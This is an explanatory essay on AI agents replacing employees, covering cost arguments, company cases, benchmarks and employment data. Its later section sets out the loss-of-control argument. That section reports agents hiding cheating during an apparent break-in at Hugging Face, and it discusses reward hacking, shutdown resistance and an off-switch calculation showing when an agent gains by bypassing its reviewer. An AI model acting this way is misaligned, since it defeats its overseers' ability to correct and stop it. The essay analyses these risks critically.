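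The example assumes that nobody has to inspect the rooms, but people often have to check the work of today's agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Some employees built monitoring tools instead, because human attention had become the bottleneck. Removing the reviewer therefore saves her $10 and also lets the company run more agents.

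Competition also pushes companies to use agents. Suppose a rival uses agents to do the $60 task for $32 and charges customers $45. A company that still pays a person $60 must lose money on each sale, lose customers or start using agents too. Once every company uses them, prices may fall until customers get most of the saving, and the companies could end up no more profitable than before.

Barnett and colleagues go further and call full automation inevitable. As evidence, they cite inventions that different people made independently, such as the aluminium smelting process that Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult each discovered in 1886. Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, objects that people can choose which technologies to develop ahead of others. The aluminium example is evidence that somebody will invent a thing once it becomes possible, but it is much weaker evidence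 of how employers will use it. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments can easily restrict a technology, such as nuclear power, when a substitute works about as well for a similar price. By that reasoning, replacement is inevitable only if AI tools that assist employees turn out to be much worse value than agents that replace them.

### What companies say they have done

*AI agents are here* (Kahn, 2025) reports one of the clearest cases of substitution, as described by Craig Le Clair, an analyst at the research firm Forrester. A Dutch insurer had 15 contractors in Bulgaria who sorted emails about claims and uploaded the attachments. Agents took over the work, and the insurer dismissed all 15. Kahn also describes a McKinsey pilot in which an agent cut the time needed to plan a client project from 20 days to two, but a person still had to check its output.

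In 2025 Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that he had cut the support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". He said that agents had handled about 1.5 million customer conversations, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*. People had handled about as many over the same period, with similar satisfaction scores. These scores are weak evidence that the agents did equally good work, because the agents may have handled simpler questions.

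Salesforce's spokesperson described the change more mildly in People Matters' *Salesforce says fewer support roles needed as AI cuts workload, redeploys employees*. The company was receiving fewer support cases, no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and had moved "hundreds" of employees into other work, such as sales. Those transfers don't account for most of the 4,000, although ordinary departures could account for many of the rest.

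Benioff also said support costs had fallen by 17%, according to TechRepublic's *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*. A 44% cut in staff would normally save more, unless most people left late in the period or the agents were expensive. In August 2026 Salesforce cut another 133 jobs in its third round of layoffs that year. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round* that the company's official filings did not give AI as a reason, but Benioff did.

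McDermott says ServiceNow would have created the 6,000 jobs in 2026 without AI. He said that headcount had stayed flat while revenue kept growing at the previous year's rate, and that AI had led to no layoffs. ITPro doubts the number. ServiceNow had 29,187 full-time employees at the end of 2025, so 6,000 hires would have increased its staff by about a fifth. It had added fewer than 3,000 people in 2025 and had never added 6,000 in a year.

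McDermott's other figures suggest that some existing jobs disappeared too. ServiceNow gained 3,500 people through acquisitions and cut about 1,000 jobs earlier in the year. If its headcount really stayed flat, about 3,500 people must have left without being replaced. He and Benioff also have a reason to present such numbers favourably, because their companies sell agents to other employers.

In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. In terms of the cost example, Klarna seems to have underestimated L.

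### Brynjolfsson's case for augmentation

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that businesses and engineers put too much effort into imitating people and too little into helping them do new things. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, automated all the work of ancient Greece. The Greeks would have had plenty of pottery without having to make it, but no vaccines or aircraft. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from things nobody could make at the time.

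Brynjolfsson also worries about who receives the gains. Workers can bargain for a share of what they help produce when their employer can't do without them. If machines can replace them, they lose that bargaining power, and wealth and political influence may pass to whoever owns the machines. He calls this a trap because people without economic power would struggle to change the arrangement.

Barnett and colleagues have a strong reply to the argument about Greece, which is that Daedalus's machines could do only existing jobs, while an agent that could do any job could also invent the vaccine. They expect automation to produce new medicines and industries, and they argue that a human assistant would eventually slow this down. They accept that AI will mostly augment people in the short run, because its abilities are still limited. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic's employees produced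 more as they adopted AI tools, although the company was also hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions.

Anthropic's economic model illustrates how replacing workers could create more wealth than augmenting them and still leave many workers poorer. In its "substantial" scenario, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, and US output is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI. In its "extreme" scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge tasks by itself and creates almost no new ones for people. Output is then 32.4% higher, but knowledge workers' wages and job prospects suffer. These results depend heavily on the model's assumptions, including very rapid adoption in the extreme scenario.

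Tech Newsday reports that Matthew Barnett of Mechanize thinks the benefits of a much wealthier society would outweigh the harm to people who lose their jobs, but that the company has no detailed plan for dealing with those losses. His argument depends on the wealth being shared. An employer choosing between a tool that helps employees and an agent that replaces them has little reason to consider this, because it keeps the wages it saves while former employees and the state bear much of the cost of unemployment. Brynjolfsson adds that US taxes strengthen the incentive to replace employees, since they fall more heavily on wages than on capital. Replacing employees can therefore look cheaper to an employer even when keeping them would be equally good for the economy.

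## How much of an employee's work agents can do

Most tests of agents measure success on single tasks, so a high score doesn't show how reliable an agent is over many tasks or whether it could do a whole job. An agent may refund the right customer £45, but the shop can't stop checking its refunds until it can get nearly all of a thousand right, including the unusual ones. Even that would not be enough to replace an employee, who also does things that aren't on any list of tasks. She remembers which supplier sent cracked lids last spring, asks her manager when the policy makes no sense, and changes how she works after a mistake.

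### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of how much work agents can do, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them, then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than a person on tasks it completes.

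| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The values up to Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. The 2025 paper found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the January 2026 figures, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024.

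METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Making the estimate requires tasks that the agent often fails. If only a few are long enough for the newest models to fail, a handful of results can change the estimate by many hours. Shorter estimates are also rough. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks and over an hour longer on the larger set.

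A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, so METR also estimates an 80% horizon. In the 2025 paper, it was about a fifth of the 50% horizon. At that ratio, an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon can do two-hour tasks 80% of the time. A 99% horizon would interest employers more, but METR doesn't publish one because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

METR also says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a day's work in any job. Its tasks come with complete instructions and results that a program can check, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole. The people METR timed were also new to each project, so an employee who knows the company's software may need far less than two hours for what METR counts as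 a two-hour task.

### How errors add up

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a single failed step ruins it, and the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. The agent's chance of finishing the job correctly is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. Small gains in accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible, but at 99.9% per step, the chance of finishing a 1,000-step job correctly is again about 37%.

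This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody repairs them, but agents do repair some. A coding agent whose change breaks a test will see the failure on its next pass and can try again. If an agent with 99% accuracy per step notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors, it is effectively 99.9% accurate and finishes the 100 steps about 90% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes.

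An agent can't repair an error without some sign of it, though. If the refund agent misreads the returns policy and pays the wrong customer, the payment system reports only that the payment went through. A second agent can help by checking the first one's work. In *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, found that agents were too optimistic about their own output, and that results improved when a separate critic agent opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back.

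AI judges also miss flaws in the work they check. When the Center for AI Safety built one to replace its human evaluators, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans accepted 6.25%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude. To catch this, a judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it, and agents are still weak at operating such software.

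Agents' errors also cluster on particular tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would probably not help with the third it always failed, whereas if every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would give an 87.5% chance of at least one success. A company would do better to find out which tasks the agent always gets right and give it only those.

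### Tests on paid work

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, collected the projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork. They include product animations, floor plans, music and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost the client $200. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its result with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. Three evaluators vote on each project, and they agree 94.4% of the time.

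When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent scored 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 4.17% in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% that summer. By late October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project in 240.

Some of this rise comes from better test conditions. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. Agents now get up to 24 hours, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and a critic. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had much more time and software than the first agents and scored only about 4%, so most of the later increase probably comes from better models, the critic, or both.

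These results don't fit the time horizons well. METR gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, slightly longer than the median RLI project took, but the model completed about one project in 24. The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the RLI did not fall as projects got longer. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at quick jobs such as transcribing music. Length seems to predict difficulty much better in programming than in freelance work generally. In Scale Labs' rankings, Claude Opus 5 completes 99.4% of the tasks in one coding test, which shows how uneven agents' abilities are.

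Giving every project to Fable 5 could cost a client more than hiring freelancers, even with a 15.8% automation rate. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it spent all of that on a typical $200 project, and the client paid a freelancer to redo every failure, the expected cost would be about $318 ($150 + 0.842 × $200), before the cost of review. The client would save money only by choosing the kinds of project that agents do well. When the test launched, those were mainly audio editing, logos and other images, report writing and data retrieval.

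Agents look much more capable on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote the tasks, such as preparing a quote for a buyer of medical equipment or answering a question about a retirement savings plan. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the agent's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14% by February 2026, for a combined score of 74%.

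Most GDPval tasks end in a document, while many RLI projects end in a video or a 3D model, which probably accounts for much of the gap. GDPval also puts everything the agent needs into one set of instructions. The instructions don't change partway through a task, and the agent never has to find the right version of a file. RLI projects are similarly self-contained, and RLI excludes work that involves talking to clients, such as tutoring and customer service. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even near-perfect scores would mean people delegate and check more of their work, but would not show that agents can do whole jobs.

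More recent results come from a version of GDPval run by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026), which compares agents with each other instead of with people. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that judges would prefer Sol's work about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so a more capable model may do worse at office work if it stops early. On a separate test of reasoning about professional documents, Astra met every requirement in 31% of attempts. A document that meets most of its requirements may still be useful if an employee can finish it, but otherwise it needs to meet all of them.

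### An agent in charge of a shop

None of these tests lasts long enough to show whether an agent learns from its mistakes. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an agent called Claudius, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people from the start-up Andon Labs restocked the shelves.

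The agent Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. An employee with this record would have failed at the job, even if she had handled each sale well.

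The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with losses had largely disappeared by December. The agent now ran on newer models, had customer records and could see what each item had cost. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic counts among the most effective changes. But the company changed many things at once, and staff had grown tired of pressing for discounts, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from a better model.

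Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses, which may be why this supervisor helped less than the critic did in the RLI. The two agents nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance before an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. People still had to stock the shelves and resolve the agents' problems with customers.

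In 2026 Andon Labs rented a shop in San Francisco for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees to manage, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Luna chose the goods and hired the staff, but people helped with the lease and permits, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna also scheduled nobody for opening day and had to find someone at the last minute.

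That August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Many managers would have dismissed the worker sooner. According to Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written, and somebody had to remind it. Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so Luna never had full control over the dismissal.

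The shop does not seem to be doing well. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relayed a local reporter's account of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. Andon Labs also has an agent running a café in Stockholm, where business boomed in the first two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Two weeks is too short to judge a café, especially one that people may visit because an AI runs it. Many shops with human managers also fail, and neither experiment includes a comparable business run by a human.

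### Output inside companies

Programmers have used agents more than most workers, so the best field evidence comes from them. In a 2026 study by He and colleagues, 802 developers opened pull requests (proposed changes to a program) at 2.09 times their baseline rate. This could mean twice as much useful work, the same work split into smaller pieces, or more changes that colleagues have to correct. Without a comparison group of similar developers who don't use agents, researchers also can't tell how much of the increase came from agents and how much from other changes over the same period.

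Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A simple model can explain the gap between coding and releases. If writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a release and becomes 2.8 times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the company can release about 30% more. The rest of the effort goes into deciding what to build, reviewing it and fixing it. Wilmers and colleagues found that reviewing was also the bottleneck at Anthropic.

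Downloads are an imperfect measure of value, because a release can make existing users happier without attracting new ones. Even so, a company that looked only at the 180% figure might lay off far too many programmers.

There is even less evidence that agents affect company profits. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier, but the share of respondents that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Agents may still be new at many of these companies, competition may have forced companies to pass the savings on to customers, or the agents may achieve little. The survey relies on managers' own estimates and can't distinguish between these explanations.

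### Effects on jobs

The most discussed evidence on employment comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who use payroll records to compare workers in jobs with different levels of exposure to AI. In the August 2026 update of their "Canaries" study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement across the whole workforce. Even a large gap among early-career workers could barely affect total employment, since they made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026).

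The 19% is a difference between groups, so it does not mean that employers dismissed 19% of young workers. They may have hired fewer young workers, or more people in other jobs. Payroll records don't show which employers bought agents. A job counts as exposed if AI could do or assist with much of its work, whether the employer uses an agent, a chatbot or no AI at all.

In the Stanford indicators, employment trends correlate with how much people in an occupation use AI to automate tasks, but not with how much they use it to augment their own work. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing workers, though a correlation across occupations could have other causes. Seven of the lab's twelve broader indicators showed no evidence of an economic transformation as of May 2026.

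Lambert and Schindler suggest that remote work could explain the gap instead. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can be done from home. If employers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet, they may prefer experienced staff for those jobs, and the decline would look like an effect of AI. If remote work rather than AI is the cause, young people should fare worse in remote jobs that AI does badly, but not in exposed jobs that people do on site. Both could contribute, since a manager who already finds beginners hard to train has more reason to try an agent.

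Freelance markets should react sooner, because a client can stop buying without dismissing anyone. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Projects overall fell by 19.1%, so much of the decline was not specific to beginners. Upwork's managers said AI was hurting demand for contracts worth $500 or less, which include posters, product descriptions and simple translations. Clients can now produce many of these with a chatbot, so the figures don't show how much of the work went to agents.

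AI also brings freelancers some new work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Huxiu reports that contracts for generative AI and creative production on the platform rose by 90% in a year, while the average income from each fell by 13%. Both findings can be true if these projects pay more than others but attract a growing number of freelancers. Both companies have a commercial interest in the optimistic reading. A beginner who used to translate leaflets may not qualify for the new projects, since nearly half of the AI-related IT projects require expert experience, according to Huxiu.

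## The argument that agents lead to loss of human control

An agent that does an employee's work badly costs its owner money, but the owner can switch it off. Some researchers expect people to lose this ability as agents become more capable. Their argument assumes only that an agent is good at reaching a goal its owners did not quite intend, and that the owners can't or won't stop it. It doesn't require the agent to be conscious or to hate anyone.

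### What counts as losing control

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for a worse situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it.

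In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, before OpenAI stopped them. The breach arguably met the UN Panel's definition of loss of control while it lasted, but it did not meet the stricter definition because people regained control. The Panel's summary of its own brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, instead calls the breach a warning of one possible route to loss of control. Stuart Russell says in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* that "significant loss of control events" are already happening. Someone who disagrees may accept the same facts but define the term differently. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) avoids this dispute by grading cases by severity and duration.

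Suppose the online shop's refund agent starts paying claims that the policy rules out. If it has misread the thirty-day limit, that is a malfunction, and a clearer instruction will probably fix it. If a thief uses his own agent to file false claims, that is misuse, because the thief's agent is doing what he wants. If the shop could switch its agent off but leaves it running because it no longer employs anyone who knows how to handle refunds, that is gradual over-reliance. If a manager withdraws the agent's permission to pay and the payments continue, perhaps because the agent kept a copy of a password, the shop has lost control.

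These categories can overlap. A thief, for example, might release an agent that even he can't stop. Hindustan Times also counts slow drift and weakening supervision as loss of control, so its definition would include some cases of over-reliance.

### Five premises

The argument has five steps:

1. Training produces AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Developers specify those goals imperfectly.
3. Most goals give an agent reason to keep running, gain resources and avoid correction.
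4. Agents will become too capable for people to check.
5. Agents will be so valuable by then that companies find it hard to withdraw them.

If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8<sup>5</sup>). It would be higher if the premises tend to be true together, as the last two probably do, since more capable agents are both harder to check and worth more money. Even a one-in-three chance would be alarming for a harm that people might be unable to reverse.

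Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Panel, gives a shorter list of conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He argues that the Hugging Face breach met all three.

### Whether agents have goals

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever led to a high score. After enough of this training, an agent that meets an obstacle looks for another way around it, much as a person who wanted to succeed would. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human ratings and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, makes the stronger claim that current training produces models that want high scores (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

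Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* objects that agents have no goals of their own. It describes the breach as obedience, since the agents broke out of their test environment to do an assigned task more perfectly. That may well be true, but Hugging Face was still breached, and an agent can escape control while pursuing a goal that somebody else gave it. The article also proposes a test of real agency: whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values. It reports that a minority of the agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical, which seems to count against its conclusion.

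Another objection is that language models may have no stable goals. The same model will argue for a policy in one conversation and against it in another if its instructions change. An agent like Claudius, which couldn't keep to its own plan to end discount codes, is unlikely to carry out a long, secret plan against its owners.

This is a good reason to doubt that today's agents have lasting ambitions. But a goal only has to last as long as the task, and developers are working to make agents stick to longer tasks because customers want that. Unstable goals aren't very reassuring either, because people can't reliably direct an agent whose goals change with whatever it reads.

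### Scores that miss the point

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored about 20% more on average than human players.

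This is reward hacking. If a developer scored a refund agent by whether customers said their problem was solved, the agent could similarly raise its score by paying every claim, including the ones it should refuse. In reward tampering, a related problem, the agent interferes with the scoring itself, for example by editing the customers' answers.

Christiano warns that penalizing cheating sometimes teaches models to cheat more cleverly. Suppose an honest attempt at a task scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and succeeds 30% of the time, for an average of 0.3. A cheat scores 1 if it goes unnoticed and −1 if a checker catches it. The checker catches 90% of crude cheats, so they average −0.8 and training makes them rarer. It catches only 20% of subtle cheats, so they average 0.6, twice the average for honest attempts. Training will therefore favour subtle cheats unless the checker catches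 more than 35% of them. If the task is impossible, honest attempts always score 0, and the checker has to catch more than half.

An agent can score perfectly in training and still learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which it had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same score in training as going for the coin. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* lists this kind of error among the signs of loss of control in the Hugging Face breach.

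An agent can understand a rule and still break it. Social Europe reports that the agents in the breach expected a scorer to mark them down for cheating and tried to hide what they had done, so they evidently knew their method was unwelcome. The usual objection to the loss-of-control argument is that language models, unlike the agent in the boat game, understand what people mean. A modern refund agent, for example, doesn't need to be told that the shop doesn't want to pay everyone. This objection answers older stories about machines that take a careless order literally, but not cases where an agent knowingly breaks a rule.

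### Why an agent might resist being switched off

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that very different goals lead to some of the same subgoals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014), and philosophers now call such subgoals instrumental goals, because an agent pursues them as a means to something else. Russell's example is a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no fear of death, because it can't fetch coffee when it's off.

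More computing power and wider permissions would also help with almost any task. Correction threatens an agent's present goal because the agent would stop pursuing it. For example, if a manager changes a refund agent's goal from closing as many cases as possible to treating customers fairly, the agent will close fewer cases.

To see why this might hold for "most goals", imagine an agent that can reach one outcome by shutting down, or any of nine others by staying on. If we rank the ten outcomes at random, the shutdown outcome ranks first only one time in ten. Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*.

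But developers don't pick goals at random. They train agents to finish a task and stop, and an agent that has sent its last reply loses nothing when the harness shuts it down. Resisting shutdown also takes effort and risks discovery, so it isn't worth it for a £45 refund. The theorem also applies to agents that choose perfectly, which trained models don't do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a different objection in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argues that the case for power-seeking rests on a hidden assumption that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". A reply on the forum LessWrong, *on the adolescence of technology*, answers that this is a carefully argued conclusion, not an assumption, and that an agent with complicated preferences could still behave ruthlessly. Both could be partly right. People with many values usually want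 to stay alive, but many of them also accept being overruled at work. Whether an agent resists correction probably depends on how strongly it was trained to accept correction, which researchers can test by experiment.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and their colleagues worked out when an agent would have reason to leave its off switch alone. In their model, the agent is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to a particular person. The agent can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the agent off.

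Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. She knows which it is and will stop only the bad one. The agent's options have these expected values:

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) | −2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

The agent does best by waiting, even though no rule requires it to. The person knows something the agent doesn't, so her veto is useful to it.

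Now suppose the agent is certain that the action is worth +10, and that the person wrongly stops one good action in ten. Acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9, so the agent has a reason to bypass her. Even if the agent is not certain, it does better by acting once it is more than about 95% sure that the action is good, assuming she stops every bad action and still stops one good action in ten.

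In the uncertain case, waiting for a careless reviewer is still better for the agent than acting or switching off. If she approves 90% of good actions and 43.3% of bad ones, like the volunteers who saw the exact details in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, waiting is worth about 1.9 (0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.433 × 20). That is much less than the 6 it would be worth with a perfect reviewer.

The main assumption is that the agent's goal is to do what the person wants, and that it is only unsure what that is. If its goal is a high score instead, her veto gives it no useful information and can only lower the score. The model also assumes that the switch works, that waiting does no harm and that the agent's probabilities are accurate. An agent that estimates a 99% chance that the action is good when the real chance is 60% will act, with an expected result of −2.

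The game therefore describes an agent that somebody might build. It isn't evidence that today's agents defer to people, because they are trained to earn a high score, and that training doesn't guarantee that they will be uncertain about what people want. Even a well-designed agent would have less reason to defer as it learned what the person wanted.

### Checking work that people can't follow

The reviewers in earlier experiments missed many errors in work they could understand, and future agents may produce work that nobody can understand in the time available. At the Hindustan Times summit in November 2026, Russell asked AI developers how people could "retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves". The UN Panel asks, more practically, whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them.

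One answer is that checking work can be much easier than doing it. A sudoku can take hours to solve but minutes to check, and a computer can verify some mathematical proofs that no person would have found. But much of the work companies want from agents is harder to check. An employee can't confirm in a few minutes that a business plan is sound or that a large program has no hidden flaw. She could ask a second agent to check, but the two may share the same weaknesses, as Claudius and its chief executive did.

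People can also limit an agent without understanding its work. If the shop's bank refuses to pay out more than £2,000 a day, the agent can't spend more than that, however capable it is, unless it can change the limit or open another account. So this premise is convincing about judging an agent's work but weaker about restricting what the agent can reach. A company that gives an agent wide access to get more work out of it loses some of that protection.

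### When stopping costs too much

Bengio also worries that companies will come to depend on agents before anyone knows whether they are safe, and that the money at stake will make them hard to withdraw.

The invented task costs $60 with a person and $32 with an agent, so an insurer that does 50,000 a month saves $1.4 million a month by using the agent. Suppose it has dismissed the people who used to do the work, and an engineer then finds signs that the agent is evading its permissions. Switching the agent off for a three-month investigation would cost $4.2 million in lost savings, plus the cost of finding new staff and dealing with the backlog. If the insurer sees a 1% chance of an accident that would cost it $100 million, its expected loss is only $1 million, so it has a financial reason to keep the agent running. Other people have no say in that decision, even though their expected loss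 is $10 million if the same accident would cost them $1 billion.

Competition adds to the pressure. According to Rai's *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that AI companies should not accept excessive risks just to stay ahead of competitors. That he felt the need to say this suggests that companies are under pressure to take such risks.

Companies and governments sometimes withdraw profitable technology. Klarna started recruiting people again when its assistant's quality disappointed. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes killed 346 people, and American airlines could not fly passengers in it for about 20 months. But the airlines had other aircraft, and the harm was obvious. Lock-in is a real danger, but companies can reduce it by keeping enough employees to do the work by hand. They can then switch off their agents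 much more easily, though they have to go on paying those employees.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, over decades and under human control. Their most important point is that intelligence is different from power. For example, a good chess engine can beat any person, but anyone can unplug the computer it runs on. An agent's power depends on what people connect it to, and people can limit that power with methods engineers already use, such as minimal permissions, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

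They also argue that dangerous agents would fail long before anyone trusted them with much responsibility. If a company tells a robot to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible and the robot steals them, the company will shut it down and redesign it. Businesses usually test a new system on unimportant work first and give it more responsibility only after it has behaved well.

The argument that businesses will adopt agents gradually is a strong reply to stories in which one machine suddenly takes over the world. It is weaker against an agent that behaves well in tests and differently afterwards, because a good record then proves less. Gradual adoption also protects customers better than it protects the developer, because a new agent runs first on the developer's own network. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so they had not gone through years of careful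 adoption at a bank.

Narayanan and Kapoor may also expect too much patience from companies. Some programmers already let coding agents work overnight with the permission checks switched off. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still be right that the remedy is to make companies use ordinary precautions.

### Whether better engineering would be enough

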